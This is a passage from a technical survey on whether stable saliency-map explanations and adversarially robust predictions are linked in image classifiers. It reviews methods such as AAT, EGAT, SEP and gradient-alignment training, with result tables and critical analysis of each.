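Another term compares the true class's maps for the clean and perturbed inputs. If a pixel's score moves against its original sign, the penalty is the size of the change. If the change reinforces the score, the penalty is the change multiplied by the original score, so it falls mainly on important pixels.

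Sarkar and colleagues tested predictions and explanations on the same four datasets. Their method had 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points more adversarial accuracy than IG-SUM-NORM and slightly more stable maps. Adversarial training had higher accuracy than their method on every dataset except flowers. On flowers, the full method reached 51.5%, compared with 49.3% using only the term for the two classes and 50.0% using only the other term. These gaps are equivalent to three and two of the 136 images, respectively.

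### The FAR framework

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, wrote losses of this kind in two general forms. For an explanation method $S$ and a measure of difference $d$, they are

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(x,y)+\lambda\max_{x'} d\big(S(x'),S(x)\big)\Big]$$

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\big\{L(x',y)+\lambda\,d\big(S(x'),S(x)\big)\big\}\Big]$$

The upper objective trains the classifier on clean images and keeps only the explanation stable, as Int does. The lower objective also trains it on perturbed images, and is the same as adversarial training when $\lambda = 0$. IG-NORM is a case of the upper objective, with the clean image as the IG baseline and the ℓ1 distance as $d$. A map drawn by an expert can also replace $S(x)$ as the target.

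Ivankay and colleagues then built one new method from each form. Both use ordinary IG maps with a black baseline and measure the difference by the Pearson correlation $\rho$:

$$d=\tfrac12(1-\rho)$$

AAT uses the upper objective, and AdvAAT uses the lower. AAT is meant to resist explanation-only attacks, so the search for its perturbation stops as soon as the predicted class changes. The table gives adversarial accuracy and Kendall's correlation under an explanation-only attack, averaged over three training runs.

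| Dataset | Adversarial training | AAT | AdvAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7% / 0.19 | 0.0% / 0.72 | 77.1% / 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 69.9% / 0.58 | 0.0% / 0.82 | 41.4% / 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.9% / 0.66 | 0.4% / 0.70 | 24.9% / 0.71 |
| Traffic signs | 66.7% / 0.64 | 26.9% / 0.79 | 65.9% / 0.80 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 68.2% / 0.78 | 0.0% / 0.78 | 61.1% / 0.79 |

AAT's maps were at least as stable as those of adversarial training, but almost every PGD attack against it succeeded on four datasets. Its loss allows this because it uses the Pearson correlation, which ignores the scale of a map, and because it covers only one class.

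Ivankay and colleagues also found that map stability can depend on a network's random starting weights. They trained MNIST networks adversarially from seven types of starting weights and explained them with plain gradients. Adversarial accuracy stayed between 89% and 94%, but Kendall's correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.55. A difference in map stability between two methods may therefore mean little if each method was used in only one training run.

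### The cosine-based regularizer

Wang and Kong measure change with cosine similarity. They prove that a perturbed map with a higher cosine similarity to the clean map also has a higher expected Kendall's correlation with it, provided that the maps have no negative entries and that their differences meet further conditions. They avoid the Pearson correlation because a tiny change can swing it between −1 and 1 when all the entries of a map are nearly equal.

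Cosine similarity also ignores scale, so Wang and Kong always combine it with a loss that protects the prediction:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{rob}}(x',y)+\lambda\big(1-\cos(I_{\mathrm{IG}}(x,y),I_{\mathrm{IG}}(x',y))\big)\Big]$$

Here $L_{\text{rob}}$ is the loss from adversarial training, TRADES or MART. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to images whose true class has a low probability. The regularizer reuses the perturbed image from the chosen method. This avoids a second search, but training then does not search for the perturbation that most changes the direction of the map.

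The next table gives results without and with the regularizer. The first three columns show Kendall's correlation under an explanation-only attack, and the last shows accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

| Base method | MNIST maps | Fashion-MNIST maps | CIFAR-10 maps | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.15 → 0.38 | 0.56 → 0.58 | 37.6% → 38.2% |
| TRADES | 0.21 → 0.45 | 0.26 → 0.66 | 0.69 → 0.69 | 55.0% → 54.7% |
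| MART | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.43 → 0.43 | 0.62 → 0.63 | 56.1% → 56.5% |

Maps became much more stable in three of the nine comparisons and changed little in the other six. On CIFAR-10, TRADES alone matched IG-SUM-NORM's 0.69. The changes in PGD accuracy are within one standard error, assuming the test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Wang and Kong also used FGSM and a C&W attack, but not AutoAttack.

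They call their method IGR, for "integrated gradients regularizer". IGR also stands for input gradient regularization, an older method that penalises the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels. In the EGAT results below, "IGR" means the older method and "IGN" means IG-NORM.

### Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, from March 2026, combines stable maps with guidance about where the maps should point. Its method, EGAT, minimises a sum of four losses:

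$$L_{\text{cls}}+0.5\,L_{\text{adv}}+L_{\text{guide}}+L_{\text{mix}}$$

$L_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss on the clean image. For the adversarial part, PGD finds the perturbed image $x'$ that raises the classification loss most, as in Int2. The loss then compares the class probabilities $p$ and the Grad-CAM maps $I$ of the two images:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)+0.2\,\|I(x)-I(x')\|_2$$

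The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved, much like the penalty in TRADES. The map-consistency term has a total weight of only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

$L_{\text{guide}}$ measures the disagreement between the clean image's Grad-CAM map and a guide map. Earlier methods used hand-drawn outlines as guides. EGAT uses a greyscale copy of the image, on the theory that brightness and contrast roughly indicate where objects are. This works for a white dog on a dark rug, but for a black dog on snow, the guide is brightest on the snow. Sarkar and colleagues had made the same objection to an earlier method that trained maps to resemble the image.

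$L_{\text{mix}}$ trains the classifier on blends of two images from the same class. It penalises wrong class predictions, maps that differ from the blend of the two images' maps, and large map entries.

The experiments used eight datasets. Four contain everyday photographs in five categories (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 and VOC2007), and four contain images from wildlife cameras at different locations, in ten categories. The classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.02. The last column comes from an ablation, which removes part of a method to see what that part contributes.

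| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best baseline | EGAT | EGAT without $L_{\text{guide}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.51% | 77.43% | 98.23% | 97.34% |
| LabelMe | 4.24% | 7.31% | 55.66% | 55.66% |
| SUN09 | 7.04% | 12.38% | 52.19% | 55.23% |
| VOC2007 | 12.96% | 15.55% | 45.18% | 47.59% |
| Location 38 | 9.82% | 41.93% | 54.52% | 54.33% |
| Location 43 | 16.37% | 18.42% | 48.34% | 49.60% |
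| Location 46 | 3.61% | 3.83% | 42.40% | 42.82% |
| Location 100 | 12.13% | 24.01% | 55.27% | 62.40% |

EGAT beat every baseline by a wide margin, but the baselines do not include plain PGD adversarial training or TRADES. Most aim for stable explanations or for accuracy on new kinds of images. Only DMADA uses adversarial training, but it does so to align images from different sources, and it scored below ordinary training on six of the eight datasets. The table therefore can't show whether EGAT improves on standard adversarial training.

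In the ablation, the guide does not seem to contribute to robustness, since average adversarial accuracy was 58.1% without it and 56.5% with the full method. Removing $L_{\text{adv}}$ instead left adversarial accuracy between 4% and 36% on the seven datasets other than Caltech101.

However, $L_{\text{adv}}$ contains both the KL divergence and the map-consistency term, and no experiment removes only the map-consistency term. The version without the guide keeps this term and the map terms in $L_{\text{mix}}$, so it is not plain adversarial training either. EGAT's robustness could come entirely from the KL divergence. Setting the weight of 0.2 to zero would test this.

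The paper claims that the guide improves explanations, which it measures in two ways. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the true class's probability after removing the highlighted region, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only that region remains, so lower is better. The guide improved comprehensiveness on four of the eight datasets and sufficiency on two. To check whether maps stay stable under attack, the paper shows three example images but reports no measurements.

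The guide's quality mattered more when the test images came from a different collection than the training images. On unperturbed photographs from one such collection, VOC2007, replacing the greyscale copies with guides labelled by people raised the network's accuracy from 46.6% to 56.8%.

EGAT also had the highest or nearly the highest accuracy under FGSM, FGSM with momentum, and an attack that uses an image generator. On the wildlife images, PGD with larger budgets reduced EGAT's accuracy to around 10% to 20%. The paper reports no AutoAttack results.

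The paper links stable explanations to stable predictions by bounding how much a classifier's output can change when only the background changes. The bound depends on the size of the input gradient and how fast that gradient can change. But the explanation map in the proof is the input gradient, whereas EGAT uses Grad-CAM. The paper also asserts without proof that EGAT makes the quantities in this bound smaller than adversarial training does.

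### Stable explanations from a large learning rate

In May 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues reported that ordinary training can stabilise gradient maps without any penalty if the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, is large enough. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12 a\theta^2$ for a single parameter $\theta$, where $a$ is the curvature. One update with learning rate $\eta$ gives

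$$\theta-\eta a\theta=(1-\eta a)\,\theta$$

The updates shrink $\theta$ towards the minimum only if the curvature $a$ is below $2/\eta$. Above that limit, each update overshoots by more than the last. A large learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharply curved minima. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine a similar limit for neural networks with an earlier result that links sensitivity to the parameters with sensitivity to the pixels. Their proof covers average behaviour near the end of training and assumes a constant learning rate, though their experiments lowered it gradually.

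They tested the idea on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In the table, sensitivity is the largest distance an attack could create between the clean and perturbed gradient maps, with each map scaled to length 1. Each cell gives sensitivity, then accuracy on clean images.

| Training method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.61 / 77% | 0.11 / 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 / 78% | 0.08 / 68% |
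| Penalty on the input gradient | 0.11 / 84% | 0.08 / 74% |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 / 83% | 0.07 / 73% |

On ResNet-50, the sensitivities of 0.61 and 0.10 correspond to angles of about 36 and 6 degrees between the maps. The large learning rate did about as well as the gradient penalty and needed less computation. The transformer needed a learning rate ten times lower in its final layer to keep training stable. The evaluation measured explanations but not adversarial accuracy, so it gives no evidence that the predictions became more robust.

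A larger learning rate did not reliably stabilise maps made from a transformer's attention weights, which set how much each image patch draws on the others. A softmax makes these weights add up to 1, and a larger learning rate tends to concentrate them on fewer patches, which lets an attacker change them more. When the softmax was replaced with a function that does not fix the total, the larger learning rate stabilised these maps too.

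### Retraining the explainer

The researchers who developed ADV² proposed a defence that leaves the classifier alone and retrains the explainer. Adversarial interpretation distillation applies to explainers that are themselves trained networks, such as RTS. It adds this term to the usual training loss of the explainer $g$:

$$-\|g(x)-g(x_{\text{adv}})\|_1$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the image that ADV² produces from $x$. Because of the minus sign, the loss is lower when the explainer gives the two images different maps, whereas the other losses in this section are lower when the maps are similar. The aim is to make an attack on the classifier visible in the map.

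After retraining, RTS gave almost the same maps as before for clean images, but ADV² could no longer keep the maps for its adversarial images close to normal. The retrained explainer also reacted more strongly to random noise that made the classifier wrong. Retraining changes only the explainer, so the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before.

### Comparison of the methods

In the table, "both" means that researchers measured adversarial accuracy and the stability of maps under attack.

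| Method | Map | Measure of change | Classes | Perturbed image in training | Tested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Int | CAM | ℓ1 | True class and all others | Largest map change | Both |
| Int2 | CAM | ℓ1 | True class and all others | Largest classification loss | Both |
| IG-NORM | IG of the loss | ℓ1 | All, combined in the loss | Largest map change | Both |
| IG-SUM-NORM | IG of the loss | ℓ1 | All, combined in the loss | Largest sum of loss and map change | Both |
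| Sarkar and colleagues | IG | Evenness, weighted ℓ1 | True class and likeliest wrong class | Largest sum of loss and map change | Both |
| AAT | IG | Pearson correlation | One | Largest map change | Both |
| AdvAAT | IG | Pearson correlation | One | Largest sum of loss and map change | Both |
| Cosine regularizer | IG | Cosine similarity | True class | Taken from the base method | Both |
| EGAT | Grad-CAM | ℓ2 | One | Largest classification loss | Predictions; map stability only by example |
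| Large learning rate | Input gradient | None | None | None | Explanations |
| Interpretation distillation | RTS | ℓ1, rewarding change | Not specified by class | ADV² | Explanations |

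## Whether stable explanations cause robust predictions

If explanation maps satisfy completeness and are stable, in the sense that the two-class discrepancy stays below half the margin, the prediction cannot switch to the target class. The converse does not hold. Suppose a perturbation changes the map for "cat" from (3, 1) to (1, 3) and leaves the map for "dog" at (1, 0). The cat logit stays at 4 and the dog logit at 1, so the classifier still predicts "cat" with a margin of 3. But the cat map has moved by an ℓ1 distance of 4, so the two-class discrepancy is 2, which exceeds half the margin, 1.5.

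Maps can also move because all the logits move together. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so if a perturbation raises the cat logit from 4 to 14 and the dog logit from 1 to 11, the probabilities stay the same, but each complete map has to move by at least 10. Similarly, Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy, as *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recounts.

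The guarantee fails under other definitions of stability. A linear classifier with the logit $100x$ has a gradient of 100 everywhere, so its gradient map never changes, but moving $x$ by 0.03 changes the logit by 3. AAT's maps were also stable on MNIST, where its adversarial accuracy was 0%.

The theorem also does not establish what makes a network robust after training on the discrepancy. A penalty on changes in complete maps also limits changes in the logits, and stable logits are enough for a stable prediction. One could test whether the maps contribute anything by training a control network on the same schedule with a penalty on logit changes alone. TRADES comes close to this control, but Boopathy and colleagues ran it with a low penalty weight.

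### The SEP experiments

The main evidence against a link comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (a different group from the one behind IG-NORM). They tried to change the stability of explanations without changing the robustness of predictions. Their method, SEP, adds a map term to adversarial training:

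$$L(x_{\text{adv}},y)+\lambda\,\|I(x+\zeta)-I(x)\|_2^2$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is an image that PGD has perturbed to raise the classification loss, and $\zeta$ is random noise. A positive $\lambda$ trains the network to keep its map steady under noise, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it for changing the map. They mostly set $\lambda$ to 50,000 or −3,000. The map was usually gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. They tested four types of network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and one of the four networks on ImageNet as well.

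To measure the robustness of explanations, they ran an explanation-only attack, which alters one image to make its explanation map resemble another image's. The attack loss is the squared ℓ2 distance between the two maps. They took a higher loss at the end of the attack to mean a more robust explanation, because the altered image's map was still further from the target map. On CIFAR-10 they used 150 images, which form 22,350 ordered pairs.

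The table gives the results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with losses in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Training | Loss at start | Loss at end | End ÷ start | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.38 | 6.21 | 0.60 | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 16.91 | 6.91 | 0.41 | 35.11% |
| SEP, positive weight | 3.57 | 1.27 | 0.36 | 35.25% |
| SEP, negative weight | 19.00 | 7.59 | 0.40 | 34.86% |

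The two SEP networks differ by a factor of six in final loss and by 0.4 percentage points in adversarial accuracy. Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that robust explanations and robust predictions have no inherent relationship.

### What the attack loss measures

The attack loss is the distance to the attacker's target map, not the distance from the clean map. If all of a network's maps look alike, the loss is low before the attacker changes anything. The network with a positive weight, whose training rewards steady maps, can therefore score as having the least robust explanations.

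The loss is also an absolute distance, so shrinking every map lowers it. Multiplying all the maps of the adversarially trained network by 0.46 would reduce its starting loss from 16.91 to 3.57, the value for the positive weight. The final loss would fall from 6.91 to 1.46, close to the 1.27 in the table.

The definition includes no step that scales each map to a fixed total before the comparison. If the software scaled them anyway, spreading the maps over more pixels would have a similar effect. Two maps that each sum to 1 and do not overlap have a squared distance of 0.5 if each covers 4 pixels evenly, and 0.125 if each covers 16. In Chen, Huang and colleagues' example maps, the positive weight spreads the scores over more pixels and the negative weight concentrates them. They too attribute the differences in final loss mainly to the starting distance.

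Dividing the final loss by the starting loss removes the effect of scale. The ratio is between 0.36 and 0.41 for the three adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, so the attack closed about the same share of the distance on each. On ResNet-18, a larger network, the ratio reverses the ranking by final loss. The network trained with the negative weight had the highest final loss, but the attack closed 48% of the distance on it, compared with 32% for plain adversarial training.

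Scale does not fully explain the results. With the small MNIST architecture, the ratio was 0.66 for the network trained with the positive weight and about 0.8 for the other two adversarially trained networks, while adversarial accuracy stayed between 89% and 91%. This suggests more strongly than the CIFAR-10 result does that explanation stability can vary without a similar change in robustness.

Some of the figures are hard to trust. On Fashion-MNIST, the small adversarially trained network scored 62.85% on clean images and 73.98% under attack, but worst-case accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. All the accuracies under attack come from PGD with 10 steps. According to the paper's conclusion, SEP makes explanations more robust by flattening the loss, but in the results section the flatter version had the weakest explanations.

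Even if every figure is right, the experiments do not test the theorem's condition. SEP controls how one map responds to random noise, but the theorem requires a limit on the worst-case change in two classes' maps. Gradient times input is also not complete in general. For the function $x^2$, it gives $2x^2$, twice the output. Chen, Huang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with IG, which is complete, and found final losses of 2.5 and 14.8 at almost the same adversarial accuracy (32.3% and 32.4%). That test still used random noise and a single map.

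All the SEP networks were also trained on adversarial images, which could keep accuracy near 35% even if the map term had no effect. Training a network with the map term but no adversarial loss would be more informative, because any robustness could come only from the map term.

### Smoother maps without more robust predictions

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, also found that explanations can become more stable without predictions becoming more robust, using a different method. They added a block to adversarially trained networks that blurs an early layer's feature maps. They measured stability with relative output stability, which compares the change in a saliency map with the change in the logits; lower values are better. For gradient maps on Fashion-MNIST, blurring improved relative output stability from 13.12 to 11.77, but adversarial accuracy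 fell from 67.7% to 66.8%. For integrated gradients maps on CIFAR-10, it improved from 4.48 to 4.36, while adversarial accuracy fell from 54.3% to 53.9%.

Their analysis of a single-layer model suggests why this can happen. The change in a gradient map depends on curvature (how fast the gradient varies from one input to the next), while the change in the logit depends mainly on the gradient's size. Training can reduce curvature without changing the gradient's size, as in the linear classifier with the logit $100x$.

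They also report that adversarial training itself made relative output stability worse on all three of their datasets, from 2.33 to 2.55 for gradient maps on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training makes the logits move less, and dividing by a smaller change in the logits raises the score, so the maps did not necessarily move more.

### Robust classifiers have more interpretable gradients

*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* notes that a stable map is not necessarily interpretable, since it can consistently highlight a misleading region. Research on interpretability and robustness has mostly studied plain gradients. A classifier has perceptually aligned gradients if changing an image along the gradient of a class's score makes it look more like that class to a person. With an ordinary network, the same procedure usually produces a grainy version of the original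 image.

The evidence that robustness makes gradients more interpretable is fairly consistent for images. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports clearer gradients in networks trained with a penalty on gradient size, though only by visual inspection. Tsipras and colleagues then described perceptually aligned gradients in adversarially trained networks. The effect is not limited to adversarial training, since Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found it in classifiers made robust by randomised smoothing, which combines a classifier's predictions for many noisy copies of an image.

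Geometry may explain why robust models have more interpretable gradients. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) found that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the image manifold, the small part of pixel space that realistic images occupy. It also found a trade-off between interpretable gradients and accuracy on test images. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes perceptually aligned gradients to robustness against perturbations that leave the manifold. It distinguishes weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which affect alignment and accuracy differently.

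Another explanation covers sparsity, the concentration of the gradient on a few pixels. If a logit is linear with gradient $g$, the most that an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can change it is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} g\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

For example, with a gradient of (3, −1) and a budget of 0.1, the largest change is 0.4. Resisting such attacks requires a small ℓ1 norm, and penalties on the ℓ1 norm tend to push many entries to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. As the data and the network grow and the perturbation budget shrinks at suitable rates, training selects an optimal classifier that balances a small average ℓ1 gradient norm against low complexity. The proof uses an objective that closely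 resembles adversarial training but matches it exactly only for certain losses.

Two recent papers show how far this alignment goes. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that more robust networks generally have more recognisable structure in the gradients that attackers use to reconstruct private images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in the inputs that a network accepts as belonging to a class. The two sets of directions matched no better than chance in ordinary networks and only slightly better in the most robust ones. The link may also be specific to images, since *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful for some other types of data.

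### Training for interpretable gradients

None of this shows that interpretable gradients cause robustness. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the reverse direction by training networks to copy interpretable maps. With $g$ for the gradient of the correct class's logit and $m$ for the map to copy, their loss is

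$$L(x,y)-\lambda_d\cos(g,m)+\lambda_m\|g\|_2$$

The cosine term aligns the gradient with the map, and the last term shrinks the gradient. The maps came from an adversarially trained "teacher" network. Noack and colleagues cleaned the maps by averaging the teacher's gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image and setting values close to the map's mean to zero. They compared this training with Jacobian regularisation, which shrinks the gradients of all the logits and ignores their direction. The table gives accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack.

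| Training | MNIST, budget 0.2 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 60.6% | 2.5% |
| Teacher's maps with the pixels shuffled | 54.4% | 1.9% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 56.0% | 1.8% |
| Teacher's maps | 66.9% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial training (the teacher) | 73.0% | 25.4% |

On MNIST, most of the gain seems to come from smaller gradients, since even shuffled maps raised accuracy to 54.4%. On CIFAR-10, the content of the maps mattered much more. In another MNIST test, Noack and colleagues shuffled between 10% and 100% of the pixels in each map. Accuracy under attack fell as they shuffled more pixels, even though the gradients became smaller, so gradient size cannot explain the drop.

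However, the useful maps came from a robust teacher, so the new network may have copied the teacher's robustness without interpretability having any effect. Noack and colleagues reply that averaged maps, which look clearer, usually worked better than the same teacher's raw gradients. But averaging may simply have passed on the teacher's behaviour with less noise. Noack and colleagues acknowledge that the method is impractical as a defence because it needs a teacher.

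In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers without a teacher, using only clean images and no penalty on gradient size. For each image and each class, they aligned the gradient of the class's logit with a direction that should make the image look more like that class. The simplest direction runs from the image to the average training image of the class. A more elaborate version takes the direction from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise.

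Their test used AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 had an adversarial accuracy of 0% with ordinary training, 11.2% with class averages, 24.0% with the diffusion model and 37.6% with adversarial training. On STL at 4/255, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion version had 43.5%, compared with 28.3% for adversarial training. Adding the alignment term to TRADES on CIFAR-10 raised adversarial accuracy from 43.5% to 45.8%.

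These results are more convincing than those of Noack and colleagues, because the maps did not come from a robust classifier and the attack was stronger. They still do not separate the effect of interpretability from other effects. The diffusion model's directions come from noisy versions of the image, so smoothing may explain part of the gain. A loss on the direction of the gradients can also change their size.

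### Direction or size of the gradient

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compared training for gradient direction with training for gradient size, using a vision transformer on ImageNet. One network learned to align its class gradients with the edges in each image. Another had a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of its loss gradient and no target for the gradient's direction. The last column of the table gives the correlation between saliency map strength and edge strength, both on a logarithmic scale.

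| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Correlation with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | −0.45 |
| Alignment with edges | 76.8% | 35.0% | 0.61 |
| Penalty on gradient size | 77.8% | 51.6% | 0.56 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.2% | 0.56 |

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take the 35% as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. But the network with the highest correlation was the least robust of the three trained for robustness or alignment. The penalty on size produced the same correlation as adversarial training, even though it doesn't target that correlation, and it made the network much more robust than the edge target did. Size therefore looks more important than alignment, which looks partly like a by-product.

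How well the penalty on size works also depends on the network. With the same kind of penalty, a ResNet-50 reached only 6.8% with ReLU but 30.0% with GELU, a smooth alternative. The jumps in a ReLU network's gradient make such a penalty hard to minimise.

*DeepDefense* (2025) trains the gradient at each layer to point in the same direction as that layer's features, and gives a theoretical argument for this alignment. If the loss gradient is parallel to the input, a small perturbation at right angles to the input does not change the loss, to a first approximation. But an attacker can choose a perturbation in another direction. For example, if the input is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (6, 8), raising both entries of the input by 0.03 increases the loss by about 0.42, and only a smaller gradient would reduce that increase.

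### Which claims conflict

The SEP results are consistent with the theorem, because SEP never limits the worst-case change in both classes' maps. They are also consistent with the gains from Int and Int2, because those methods use a different penalty and no adversarial loss.

Chen, Huang and colleagues contradict the general claim that more stable explanations bring more robust predictions, and AAT's 0% accuracy refutes it more clearly than their own figures do. But their statement that the two have no inherent relationship is also too broad, because the theorem proves a relationship for complete maps of both classes.

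Two results on interpretable gradients also appear to conflict. Chan and colleagues' network with image-like gradients had almost no robustness in Croce and Hein's test, whereas the edge-aligned network kept 35% under AutoAttack. Noack and colleagues had questioned whether Chan's training produces interpretable networks at all, and the results are consistent if it does not. If it does, interpretable gradients are not sufficient for robustness, and the edge-aligned network's 35% must come at least partly from something else, such as smaller gradients.
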